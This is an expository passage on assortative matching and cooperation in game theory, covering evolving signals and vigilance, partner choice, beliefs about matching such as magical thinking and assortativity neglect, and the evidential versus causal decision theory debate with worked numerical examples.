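In *Simulations of assortative matching*, Sobkowicz (2018) let both signals and vigilance evolve. Each of 1,000 individuals has a strategy, a signal strength s and an error level r. An observer identifies another individual's type correctly with probability 1 − r(1 − s), where s is the other individual's signal strength and r is the observer's error level. If the signal is 0.5, an observer who makes no effort (r = 1) is right half the time, and one with r = 0.2 is right 90 per cent of the time. Cooperators give up some payoff to make their type clear, and defectors give up some to hide theirs. Accuracy reduces every individual's payoff by ρ(1/r − 1), which is zero at r = 1 and rises without limit as r approaches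 zero.

In one pair of runs, a refused player stayed single for that encounter, and the 200 most successful individuals replaced the 200 least successful each round. With ρ = 0.2, cooperators and defectors settled into a fairly stable mixture. With ρ = 0.3 and everything else unchanged, cooperators took over, at times almost completely. With hardly any defectors left, cooperators competed mainly with each other, and those who devoted less to accuracy did better. As a result, cooperators became worse at spotting defectors, while the few defectors who survived were those with the best disguise.

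Defectors invaded several times, and the cooperators recovered because enough of them could still recognise a defector. After about 1,450 rounds, defectors invaded when hardly any cooperators could do so, took over within 14 rounds and stayed. They soon stopped disguising themselves, which should have helped new cooperators. But a mutant cooperator needed other cooperators to play with as well as the ability to spot defectors, and the two never occurred together.

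These are individual runs with particular costs, and the timing changed with the random numbers, but Sobkowicz saw similar behaviour in quite a few runs. In another version, players had to keep searching until somebody accepted them. One such population stayed at about 60 per cent cooperators for a long time, then swung between near-total cooperation and near-total defection within tens of rounds, and then settled back to roughly its earlier mix.

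A steady supply of defectors can prevent this decay by keeping vigilance worthwhile. Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, apply this idea to partnerships between species, in which one species directs its help towards the more cooperative members of the other. *The Evolution of Assortment with Multiple Simultaneous Games* (2015) makes the related, more general point that selection favours more assortment only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. If individuals play several cooperative games at once, this selection may last longer, presumably because the population is less likely to be uniform in all of them.

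Players can also sort themselves without signals, by leaving partners who defect. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analyse learning agents, which are programs that become more likely to cooperate when cooperating has earned higher rewards, and less likely when defecting has. Two agents stay together for another round only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise each gets a new random partner.

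We can see why variety matters from two rounds of this game. Suppose half the population cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. A random partner cooperates with probability 0.50. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who again cooperates with probability 0.50. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and such a partner probably belongs to the more cooperative half. Overall, the agent that cooperates has a 0.66 chance that its partner cooperates in the second round. The gain of 0.16 equals the variance of cooperation rates in the population. If everyone cooperated at the same rate, an old partner would be no better than a new one and the gain would be zero.

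Over two rounds, cooperating is better on average only if b times the variance exceeds 2c. Since rates between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, b must be more than eight times c, and in the example it must be more than 12.5 times c. (The paper itself gives the looser requirement b > 4c.) The condition is easier to meet in longer games because a good partnership lasts for more rounds. The opposite rule, under which pairs stay together only if both defect, gives the same gain over two rounds by leaving defectors with each other.

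The average learning process never reaches full cooperation. In the two-round game, agents become more cooperative until the variance falls to 2c/b, and then learning stops.

### When the population decides how much to sort

In the models so far, individuals choose partners. A community can also choose the rules for how partners meet, for example by admitting people to teams according to their record. Nax and Rigos let the index α change through a kind of continuous vote, while the share of cooperators still follows the replicator dynamics.

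Each individual votes for more or less assortment based on its most recent payoff. An individual that was paired with its own type is likely to vote for more if it did well and for less if it did badly. An individual that was paired with a different type is likely to do the reverse. How well an individual did depends on where its payoff lies between the highest and lowest in the game. The assortment index then moves in the direction the majority voted for, at a speed that depends on the size of the majority.

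In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the votes in each mixed pair cancel. The defector has earned 3, the most possible, and votes for less assortment, while the cooperator has earned −1, the least possible, and votes for more. If we rescale payoffs as Nax and Rigos do, about 88 per cent of cooperators paired with cooperators vote for more assortment, and the same proportion of defectors paired with defectors vote for less. As a result, α rises when cooperators are more than half the population and falls when they are less than half. The share of cooperators rises when α is above the usual threshold of 1/3 and falls when it is below.

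Once cooperators are in the majority and α is above 1/3, each therefore increases the other until everyone cooperates and α is 1. If cooperators are in the minority and α is below 1/3, both fall until everyone defects and matching is random. The votes balance at half cooperators and α = 1/3, but any small disturbance moves the population away from that point.

Nax and Rigos prove that α can settle only at 0 or 1 in all the social dilemmas they consider. To compare the two outcomes, they again mix a population from each. In our donation game, cooperation and assortment both recover if more than half of the mixture comes from the cooperative population, and both collapse if less than a third does. Between a third and a half, the result depends on whether votes or strategies change faster. Cooperation is therefore the more robust outcome in this game. Nax and Rigos find that most prisoner's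 dilemmas reach high levels of assortment and cooperation, although the exact payoffs matter.

Some snowdrift games have the opposite result. Suppose T = 1, R = 0.4, P = 0 and S = 0.1. Two cooperators earn 0.4 each, which is closer to the worst payoff than to the best, so they tend to vote for less assortment. The only people likely to vote for more are cooperators with defecting partners. If their votes raise assortment, fewer cooperators have defecting partners next time, and assortment falls back to zero.

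The all-or-nothing result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. Nax and Rigos attribute it to the absence of any cost for sorting people, and suggest that with costs, populations could settle at an intermediate α, as many real ones seem to have done. Sobkowicz's simulations give a reason to take costs seriously, because the cost of accuracy decided whether a cooperative population could defend itself. The voters are also short-sighted. A defector votes based on how its last game went, without considering whether it would do better as a cooperator in a more assortative population. The model also applies one matching rule to everybody, so cooperators cannot form a separate group that excludes the others.

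### Sorting by strategy, and parochialism

When people can tell groups apart, they may end up sorting by group even if they set out to sort by behaviour. Bilancini and colleagues show how this can happen in a population of several cultural groups. Everyone can see a partner's group, and a strategy specifies which groups to cooperate with. An egoist cooperates with nobody, a full cooperator with everybody, and a parochialist only with its own group. Matching by strategy follows the two-pool model with a fixed α. The strategies evolve, and this changes how often people meet members of their own group.

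For any α below 1, parochialists eventually outcompete full cooperators. Both receive the same help from others, because whether someone helps you depends on your group, not your strategy. But full cooperators also help outsiders in random meetings, which lowers their own payoff.

That leaves parochialists and egoists. Consider a group that makes up a fraction β of the population. In an assortative meeting, a parochialist earns b − c and an egoist earns nothing. In a random meeting, a parochialist pays c whenever the partner is from its own group, which happens with probability β. Parochialists therefore do better when α(b − c) > (1 − α)βc, or

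α > cβ / [b − c(1 − β)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is β/(2 + β). A group with a tenth of the population becomes parochial once α exceeds about 0.05, and one with half of it once α exceeds 0.20. The threshold approaches the familiar 1/3 only when the group contains nearly everyone. Small groups need less assortment because their members seldom meet each other by chance, so they seldom help an egoist from their own group.

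Suppose two groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population, and α is 0.2. The minority becomes parochial and the majority egoistic. A member of the minority cooperates in 36 per cent of its meetings, so the population average is about 7 per cent. If the majority splits into four groups of equal size, each is small enough to become parochial too, and average cooperation rises to 36 per cent.

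At α = 0.3, the same split reduces cooperation. Both original groups are parochial at this value, and average cooperation is about 78 per cent because members of the majority mostly meet each other even when matching is random. Dividing the majority into four turns many of those partners into outsiders, and cooperation falls to 44 per cent.

Members of a parochial group want to cooperate only with each other. Nobody outside the group shares this strategy, so members who meet someone with the same strategy also meet someone from their own group. An observer who saw only the meetings could easily conclude that people had preferred their own group from the start.

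The decline of full cooperators depends on whether people are matched by strategy or by what they do in a meeting. Bilancini and colleagues assume that a parochialist and a full cooperator are no more likely to meet than any other two people with different strategies, even though both may cooperate most of the time. In an earlier model in which people sorted by what they did in a meeting, full cooperation could survive if assortment was strong enough. Bilancini and colleagues also assume that nobody can pass for a member of another group. If people could, egoists would have a reason to pose as members of a parochial group, and its members would face the same problem of disguise as Sobkowicz's cooperators.

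## Modelling what a player believes about matching

In most of the models so far, individuals inherit or copy a strategy rather than choosing whether to cooperate, and the index α describes whom they meet. A player who chooses must first form a view of its partner, and that view may be wrong. We therefore need a second index, ω, which is the value of α that the player believes and acts on. The true index α still determines what cooperators and defectors earn.

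### A rule for choosing

Suppose a player applies the two-pool model to its own situation. It thinks that with probability ω its partner will make the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is. Otherwise it expects a random member of the population, and it believes that a share m of the population cooperates. Using hats for beliefs, its chance of having a cooperating partner is

p̂ = ω + (1 − ω)m if it cooperates and q̂ = (1 − ω)m if it defects.

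These are the earlier formulas for p and q, with ω in place of α and m in place of x. The player expects S + p̂(R − S) from cooperating and P + q̂(T − P) from defecting. It does better by its own lights to cooperate when the difference is positive:

(S − P) + ω(R − S) + (1 − ω)m[(R − S) − (T − P)] > 0.

The first term, which is negative, is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. The second is the gain from the extra chance of a cooperating partner that the player believes cooperating brings. The third concerns partners from the random pool, who cooperate or not regardless of what the player does. When such a partner cooperates rather than defects, a cooperator gains R − S and a defector gains T − P, so only the difference between these gains matters.

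In the donation game both gains equal b, so the third term disappears and the rule becomes ω > c/b. The player doesn't need any opinion about how many people cooperate. In other prisoner's dilemmas it does, as these minimum values of ω show:

| Believed share of cooperators m | 3, 2, 0, −1 (donation game) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
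| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who expect others to cooperate are harder to persuade to cooperate themselves, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. The opposite is true with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and −1.

If ω = 0, the rule reduces to the comparison under random matching, which favours defection for every m. A player who cares only about its own payoff and sees no link between its choice and its partner's will therefore defect, however optimistic it is about other players. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) studies a different kind of subjective belief, about how altruistic the partner is, and argues that such beliefs, which may be mistaken, are what sustain cooperation. But its players may care about each other's payoffs, so what they expect of a partner can affect their choices without any belief about matching.

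The values of α and ω can differ. Suppose the donation game has b = 3 and c = 1, 20 per cent of the population cooperates, and the true index is 0.1. A player who believes that ω is 0.5, and who is right about the 20 per cent, expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting, so it cooperates. Its belief changes its behaviour but not the matching process, so cooperators in this population actually average −0.16 and defectors 0.54.

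A player might hold such a belief because partners come from the same school, think alike, or can sense an intention to defect. The rule is the same in each case, though whether all of these are good reasons to cooperate is a separate question. A player can also follow the rule without the belief. The type that Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* gives some weight to the payoff it would get if its partner used the same strategy. If that weight equals ω, it ranks cooperation and defection exactly as a player who holds the belief does, but without a mistaken expectation.

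### Perceived similarity

Ilan Fischer, of the University of Haifa, proposed a theory with a single number in place of ω and m. He called it subjective expected relative similarity. A player estimates the probability s that it and its partner will make the same choice. It then expects sR + (1 − s)S from cooperating and sP + (1 − s)T from defecting, so it cooperates when

s > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

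The fraction on the right is the game's similarity threshold. For payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 it is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Fischer's player uses the same s whichever choice it is considering. In our notation, a cooperator expects a match with probability ω + (1 − ω)m, and a defector with probability ω + (1 − ω)(1 − m). Unless ω is 1, these are equal only if m = 1/2, and then

s = (1 + ω)/2.

Fischer's theory is therefore the case in which a player thinks the random pool is evenly split. A threshold of 5/7 for s corresponds to ω = 3/7, or about 0.43, which is the middle entry in the table for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. If s is below one half, ω is negative, and the player thinks its partner is more likely than not to make the opposite choice.

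The simplification makes the theory easy to apply, because an experimenter can ask people how similar they feel to a partner and compare the answers with a threshold calculated from the payoffs. But it also removes a difference between games that the fuller rule keeps. The threshold is also 5/7 for the payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1, so a player with a given s should make the same choice in both games. Under the fuller rule, someone who thinks that 10 per cent of people cooperate, and whose ω is 0.4, cooperates in the first game and defects in the second.

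The theory also covers games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Similarity matters to a player if its best choice when the partner is certain to do the same differs from its best choice when the partner is certain to do the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner is certain to do the same chooses between R and P, so it cooperates. If the partner is certain to do the opposite, the player chooses between S and T, so it defects. Similarity matters to at least one player in 57 of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties.

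In a single meeting, players have to guess s from cues such as a shared nationality or similar attitudes, but in repeated play they can calculate it from past rounds. In the simplest repeated version of the theory, s is the fraction of earlier rounds in which both players did the same thing. Awkwardly, this means that a player should sometimes cooperate with a partner who always defects. If both have defected for ten rounds, all ten rounds match, so s is 1 and the player should cooperate. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where the threshold is 2/3, the partner could then exploit the player five times before s fell to the threshold.

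The count goes wrong because mutual defection has two possible explanations. The partner may be responding to whatever makes the player defect, or it may defect whatever happens. In our terms, ω may be high or m may be low, and a player who has only ever defected can't tell which. (Fischer's later work on repeated games also takes into account whether the opponent tends to become more similar.)

### Magical thinking

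*Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) keeps ω and m separate. Its players act as if choosing an action made the partner more likely to choose it too. Each player has its own degree of magical thinking, our ω, and a player with ω = 0 is the ordinary player of game theory.

Daley and Sadowski's main addition is a restriction on m, a player's belief about how many people cooperate, which so far could be anything. They require m to fit with what the player believes about everyone else's magical thinking. All players have the same belief about how ω varies across people, described by a function F, where F(ω) is the share of people whose value is at most ω. From F, players work out who would cooperate, and m must match the result.

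To see how this works, put the payoffs on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let G = (T − R)/(R − P) be the gain from defecting against a cooperator on this scale, and L = (P − S)/(R − P) the loss avoided by defecting against a defector. The decision rule becomes

ω/(1 − ω) > mG + (1 − m)L.

The left side increases with ω, so any equilibrium has a cutoff ω*. Players with ω above ω* cooperate and those below it defect, so m = 1 − F(ω*). A player at the cutoff is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, given this value of m.

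We can solve this for two example populations. In one, all values of ω from 0 to 1 are equally common. In the other, F(ω) is the square root of ω, so half the players have a value below 0.25.

| Game | Evenly spread ω: cutoff | Cooperators | Mostly low ω: cutoff | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, −1 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.33 | 42% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.41 | 36% |
| 4, 3, 1, −1 | 0.41 | 59% | 0.46 | 32% |

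As expected, there is less cooperation in the second population. The cutoff can move in either direction, depending on the payoffs. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a player with ω = 0.43 defects in the first population and cooperates in the second, because there are fewer cooperators to exploit. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1, the same player cooperates in the first population and defects in the second.

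Some populations have more than one equilibrium. Suppose nearly everyone has an ω close to 0.4 and the payoffs are 4, 3, 1, −1. If players expect almost everyone to cooperate, the minimum ω for cooperating is about 1/3, so they cooperate. If they expect almost everyone to defect, the minimum is about 1/2, so they defect. Either expectation turns out to be correct. Daley and Sadowski prove that every prisoner's dilemma has a single cutoff if F is never too steep, and that the exact limit on its slope at each point is F(ω)/[ω(1 − ω)]. Both populations in the table meet this condition.

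### What the axioms establish

Nobody can observe ω directly. Daley and Sadowski therefore asked what pattern of choices would show that people behave as the model describes. Their data are each player's preferred action in every possible prisoner's dilemma, played once against an anonymous partner. They impose five conditions, or axioms:

1. Adding the same amount to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes nobody's choice.
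2. As G and L change smoothly, no player jumps from strictly preferring one action to strictly preferring the other without being indifferent in between.
3. If a player is willing to defect, raising G or L makes it strictly prefer to defect.
4. If a player strictly prefers to defect in two games, it also does so in any game whose G and L lie on the straight line between them. The same holds for cooperating.
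5. If one player starts defecting at lower temptations than another, its choice is also more sensitive to G, relative to L, at the point where it switches.

The last of these compares two players, which is unusual for an axiom about choice. A player who gives up on cooperation early does so while most others still cooperate, so they should care mainly about G, the gain from exploiting cooperators. A player who holds out longer is still undecided in games where most others defect, so L should matter more to them.

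Daley and Sadowski prove that choices satisfy all five axioms if and only if the magical-thinking model can produce them with an F that meets the slope condition. They also prove that the choices reveal each player's ω and its position in the perceived distribution, F(ω).

We can see how by plotting games with G on one axis and L on the other. The games in which a player is undecided form a straight line, and the player defects in games above it and cooperates in games below it. An undecided player is at the cutoff, so it thinks that people with a lower ω than its own defect and the rest cooperate. Its m is therefore the same in every game on the line. We can work out m from the line's slope, and then ω from its height.

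Suppose a player is undecided both in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, where G = 1 and L = 1/2, and in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1, where G = 1/2 and L = 1. The expected cost of cooperating must be the same in both games, so m = 1/2. That cost is 0.75, so ω/(1 − ω) = 0.75 and ω = 3/7. We can find ω more easily with donation games, because m doesn't matter in them. We raise the cost of helping until the player stops cooperating, and ω is the value of c/b at that point.

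This result describes behaviour and leaves open what players are thinking. Daley and Sadowski treat magical thinking as an error, but they point out that some philosophers recommend cooperating with similar partners, arguing that one's own choice is evidence of theirs. A player who followed that advice could make exactly the same choices. The axioms also don't require F to be accurate. The players in the table might all believe that ω is evenly spread when most people's is close to zero. Daley and Sadowski's *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016) works out what else the data must show for F to be correct. Each player must switch to defection at one fixed level of cost, with that cost calculated from how often people actually defect. Also, no large group of players can behave identically, apart from those who always cooperate or always defect.

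Daley and Sadowski find good experimental support for the third axiom but acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied the pattern the fifth describes. Since the fifth axiom is what allows everyone to share the same F, there is better evidence that individuals respond sensibly to temptation than that they view one another in the same way.

### Telling belief from altruism

An alternative explanation is that people cooperate because they care about their partners. In the donation game, choices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. If an altruist values a partner's payoff at a fraction a of its own, it gains ab from helping and loses c. It therefore helps when a > c/b, which is the same condition that applies to ω.

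Other prisoner's dilemmas do separate altruists from magical thinkers. Suppose T, R, P, S = 2, 1, 0, −1, and the most altruistic member of a population values others' payoffs half as much as its own. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 and defecting is worth 0, so it is indifferent. If T rises to 3, cooperating is worth 0.5 because the partner gains more, while defecting is still worth 0. The greater temptation to defect has made the altruist more willing to cooperate, which breaks the third axiom. For a magical thinker, by contrast, a higher T makes defecting more attractive if it sees any chance of meeting a cooperator from the random pool, and otherwise makes no difference.

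The supplement shows that two other kinds of concern for others, a dislike of unequal outcomes and a desire to return kindness for kindness, also conflict with the axioms. In the models of both, players cooperate only if they expect enough cooperation from others, so universal defection is always an equilibrium. If temptation rises in a cooperating population, cooperation at some point collapses all at once, whereas the second axiom requires each player to pass through indifference.

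A simpler explanation, that people get a warm glow from cooperating, could reproduce the magical thinkers' choices only if the glow grew with the gap between R and P and didn't depend on how strong a temptation the player had resisted. Daley and Sadowski find it hard to explain why a warm glow would behave this way, whereas the same pattern follows directly if players believe their partners may do the same as they do.

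The explanations also predict different behaviour when we change who moves and when. If the partner receives a payoff but makes no choice, an altruist should be as generous as before, but a magical thinker should take the larger payoff for itself because its partner has no choice for it to influence. A magical thinker should also defect if it already knows what its partner has done.

Suppose instead that the partner has already chosen but the choice is still secret. People who think they influence others should cooperate less than they would if the partner had yet to choose. People who only think others are like them should cooperate just as much, because the order of moves doesn't change how similar the partner is. Both groups have the same ω in an ordinary simultaneous game, so changing the order is one of the few ways to find out which belief ω represents.

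### The same belief in other games

If ω and F are features of people and not of the prisoner's dilemma, values estimated from prisoner's dilemmas should also predict behaviour in other settings. Once those values are fixed, almost nothing else in the model can be adjusted.

In the snowdrift game with payoffs 3, 2.5, 0, 2, an even spread of ω raises the share of cooperators from 80 to about 90 per cent. Daley and Sadowski prove that it always raises the share in games of this kind, and that the increase shrinks to zero as R and P become equal.

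In the stag hunt, magical thinking can rule out the outcome in which everyone hunts hare. Hunting stag still pays 4 with a partner and 0 alone, but the value of a hare now varies. If ω is spread evenly, everyone hunting stag is the only equilibrium as long as a hare is worth less than 3. Those with the highest ω hunt stag whatever they expect of others, which makes it worthwhile for those with slightly lower ω, and so on down to those with the lowest. When a hare is worth more than 3, this process can stop before it reaches everyone, and there are also equilibria in which some people hunt hare.

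In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different event. "The same choice" here means that both insist on their own favourite or both give way. They miss each other in both cases, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Believing that one's partner will make the same choice is therefore no reason to prefer insisting or giving way, and magical thinkers as a group behave like everyone else.

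### Learning about matching

Players in *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) form their beliefs from experience, whereas the models of Fischer and of Daley and Sadowski start from beliefs that players already have. Each simulated player keeps separate estimates, p̂ and q̂, and uses them to choose the action with the higher expected payoff. Partners can't react to a player's choice, but the player has to discover this. It does the opposite of what it intends 10 per cent of the time so that it tries both actions.

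Under the first of two learning rules, a player begins with no idea of either probability, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and applies Bayes' rule after each encounter. Write n(CD) for the number of times it cooperated and its partner defected, and likewise for the other combinations. Its estimates are then

p̂ = [n(CC) + 1]/[n(CC) + n(CD) + 2] and q̂ = [n(DC) + 1]/[n(DC) + n(DD) + 2].

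Under the second, the player also asks what it would have done in its partner's place and counts the answer as a second observation. When it cooperates, it records one imaginary cooperating partner alongside the real one. When it defects, it records an imaginary defector. The estimates become

p̂ = [2n(CC) + n(CD) + 1]/[2n(CC) + 2n(CD) + 2] and q̂ = [n(DC) + 1]/[2n(DC) + 2n(DD) + 2].

Kaznatcheev and colleagues call this quasi-magical thinking, a term they take from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. It describes people acting as if their choice could affect something it can't, without believing that it could.

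Suppose a player cooperated in ten encounters and defected in ten others, and five of its partners cooperated in each set of ten. The estimates p̂ and q̂ are both 6/12 under the first rule, and 16/22 and 6/22 under the second. Each pair gives values for ω = p̂ − q̂ and m = q̂/(1 − ω).

| Learning rule | p̂ | q̂ | ω | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Quasi-magical | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

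The two players have had the same experiences and agree that half the population cooperates, but the first defects in every prisoner's dilemma while the second cooperates in all three of our examples. The minimum ω at m = 0.5 in those examples is 0.33, 0.43 and 0.43.

More experience doesn't correct the second player's error, because half of its evidence always comes from itself. In the long run p̂ approaches (1 + p)/2 and q̂ approaches q/2, where p and q are the true probabilities, so its believed index approaches (1 + α)/2. If there is no assortment, it ends up believing the index is one half, and in the donation game it keeps cooperating as long as the benefit is more than twice the cost.

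The idea comes from *A Bayesian model of quasi-magical thinking can explain observed cooperation* (Masel, 2007), which applied it to a public goods game. As Kaznatcheev and colleagues present it, people who know little about others can learn something about them from what they themselves would do, provided they are fairly typical.

That is a reasonable way to estimate m, but it is less clear why it should affect ω. If the player in the example pooled all its observations, it would have 20 partners and 20 imaginary copies of itself, with half of each group cooperating. It would conclude that half the population cooperates and that its own choice makes no difference. Its choice appears to make a difference because the player lists each imaginary partner under the action it took itself, and so compares a record with extra cooperators to one with extra defectors.

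Even the Bayesian player can briefly act as if there were assortment. Suppose it has defected ten times against defectors and never cooperated. Its q̂ has fallen to 1/12, but its p̂ is still 1/2 because it has no evidence about cooperating. The difference is about 0.42, so it cooperates in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If the partner defects, p̂ drops to 1/3 and the player goes back to defecting after one round of cooperation, whereas Fischer's similarity count takes five rounds to register the same thing.

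### Overlooking assortment

People can also make the opposite mistake and miss assortment that exists. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2022), in *Dispersed Behavior and Perceptions in Assortative Societies*, call this assortativity neglect. People who make this mistake assume the people they meet are a representative sample of society.

In the earlier population of 1,000 with 200 cooperators and an index of 0.25, the true share of cooperators is 20 per cent. If everyone neglects assortment, cooperators infer from their own partners that the share is 40 per cent, while defectors infer that it is 15 per cent. Both act on ω = 0, and their values of m are wrong in opposite directions.

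In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this would lead both groups to defect if they chose for themselves, whatever they thought of m. Even when people's best choice depends on what others do, neglect does no harm if only the behaviour of the people they meet matters, because it does not distort what they see of those people. Frick and colleagues therefore consider situations in which behaviour in the wider society also matters.

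In an assortativity neglect equilibrium, everyone correctly perceives how the people around them behave, wrongly assumes that all of society behaves the same way, and makes the best choice given that assumption. Society could reach this equilibrium if each generation looked at its neighbours in the previous one, made the same assumption and acted on it, until behaviour stopped changing.

The main example is education. Incomes follow a bell curve with mean μ, and people tend to live near others with similar incomes. The correlation between the incomes of two people who meet is ρ, which corresponds to α because a person with income θ meets people whose average income is ρθ + (1 − ρ)μ. Each person's best investment in education is their income, plus β times the average investment in society, plus γ times the average investment among the people they meet. The first average might matter because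 of competition for jobs, and the second because children learn from their classmates. Both β and γ are positive, and they sum to less than one.

Under assortativity neglect, a person with income θ invests

s(θ) = (θ − μ)/[1 − (β + γ)ρ] + μ/(1 − β − γ).

If people understood their society correctly, γ would replace β + γ in the first denominator and nothing else would change. Average investment is the same in both cases, but neglecting assortment widens the gap in investment between rich and poor. With β = 0.4, γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, each extra unit of income raises investment by about 1.11 units if people see society correctly, and by about 1.43 if they neglect assortment.

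The gap widens because rich people see a lot of investment around them, conclude that everyone is investing, and invest more to keep up. Poor people see little and conclude that there is less to keep up with. Their neighbours, who are mostly like them, then see even more or even less. More segregation makes this worse. If ρ rises to 0.8, the figures become 1.19 and 1.92. (If investment elsewhere in society made one's own less worthwhile, so that β was negative, neglect would narrow the gap.)

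Frick and colleagues show that people need not notice that anything is wrong, because each person can find a picture of society that fits everything they see. That picture gets the distribution of income wrong in two ways. People's neighbours are less varied than society as a whole, which leads them to underestimate inequality. But they also judge incomes from what others spend on education, without realising that richer people spend more partly because their neighbours are richer. They attribute the whole difference in spending to income, which leads them to overestimate inequality.

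With ρ = 0.5 and β + γ = 0.6, the second error is larger, and people think the variance of incomes is about 1.5 times its true value. With β + γ = 0.2, the first error is larger, and they think it is about 93 per cent of its true value.

Magical thinking and assortativity neglect can look the same in a survey, because in both cases cooperators expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. Among magical thinkers, this gap can appear even when matching is random, because each group reports what it expects given its own choice. Among people who neglect assortment, it appears because the two groups have met different people. To tell them apart, we would have to ask each respondent how likely their partner is to cooperate if the respondent cooperates, and how likely if the respondent defects. A magical thinker would give two different answers, while someone who neglects assortment would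 give the same answer to both questions.

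## Whether a belief in assortment is a reason to cooperate

A player with a believed index ω cooperates in the donation game when ω exceeds c/b. Even if the belief is true and partners do tend to make the same choice, it is still disputed whether this gives a selfish player any reason to cooperate, because its choice may have no effect on its partner's. Philosophers have a general version of this dispute, in which one side evaluates acts with the same formula that gives average payoffs under assortment.

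### The same formula for fitness and for choice

Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), drew the connection. The title refers to *The Logic of Decision*, a book by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, a person values an act by averaging over its possible outcomes, giving each outcome its probability on the supposition that the person performs the act. If U(i, j) is the payoff to i against j, the value of choosing i is

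Σⱼ P(partner plays j | I play i) U(i, j).

If we read the probabilities as frequencies in a population, this is also the average payoff of strategy i under any pattern of assortment. The matching probabilities p and q are conditional probabilities of exactly this kind. Under random matching the condition makes no difference, and the formula becomes

Σⱼ P(partner plays j) U(i, j),

which resembles the way Leonard Savage's older theory calculates expected utility. Skyrms concludes that Jeffrey's theory is the right framework for evolution when strategies are correlated.

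In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002), Skyrms derives Hamilton's rule from the difference between the two formulas. In the donation game, defectors earn c more than cooperators under Savage's formula. Jeffrey's formula adds b[P(C | C) − P(C | D)] to cooperators' relative payoff, where P(C | D) is a defector's chance of meeting a cooperator. The bracketed term is α, so cooperators earn more when αb > c.

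This result concerns strategies and does not settle what a person should do. Skyrms writes that "the real players are the strategies", which persist while individuals come and go.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory, which includes Jeffrey's theory, evaluates an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, while causal decision theory evaluates it by the outcomes it would bring about. Both let the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the causal theory requires this dependence to be causal.

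The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. According to the evidential theory, it is rational to take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. On the causal theory, it is rational to take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

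*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) credits Steven Brams and David Lewis with noticing that Newcomb's problem closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent. The partner's cooperation corresponds to the million dollars, and the extra payoff a player gets by defecting corresponds to the thousand.

Evidential and causal decision theory can both be applied through the rule that a selfish player should cooperate when ω > c/b, but they define ω differently. In evidential decision theory, ω is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate if the player cooperates than if the player defects. In causal decision theory, ω is how much the player's cooperation would raise the partner's probability of cooperating. If the partner chooses in another room, unaffected by the player's choice, the causal ω is zero however alike the two are, so under causal decision theory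 a selfish player should defect.

### Three ways to become a cooperator

Take 1,000 individuals, 200 of them cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and a true index of 0.5. Cooperators have a cooperating partner 60 per cent of the time and earn 0.8 on average. Defectors have one 10 per cent of the time and earn 0.3. Now separate how an individual was matched from what it does:

| | Cooperates | Defects |
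|---|---|---|
| Has a cooperator's chance of a cooperating partner (0.6) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Has a defector's chance of a cooperating partner (0.1) | −0.7 | 0.3 |

If a mutation turns a defector into a cooperator before matching, the individual meets the partners that cooperators meet, and its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Selection depends on this difference. But the payoff rises only if the mutation comes early enough to affect whatever makes partners alike. If siblings resemble each other because they copy a parent, the parent has to change. A mutation in one child doesn't change its sibling, so the child's expected payoff falls to −0.7.

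A choice made after matching has the same effect as that late mutation. If a player matched as a defector decides to cooperate, its partner is no more likely to cooperate than before, so the player's payoff falls from 0.3 to −0.7. If a player matched as a cooperator decides to defect, its payoff rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The causal objection to cooperating is that switching does not change whom a player has met, and defecting yields 1 more in either row. Defecting is also the better choice under the evidential theory if the player knows which row it is in and its choice carries no further information about its partner.

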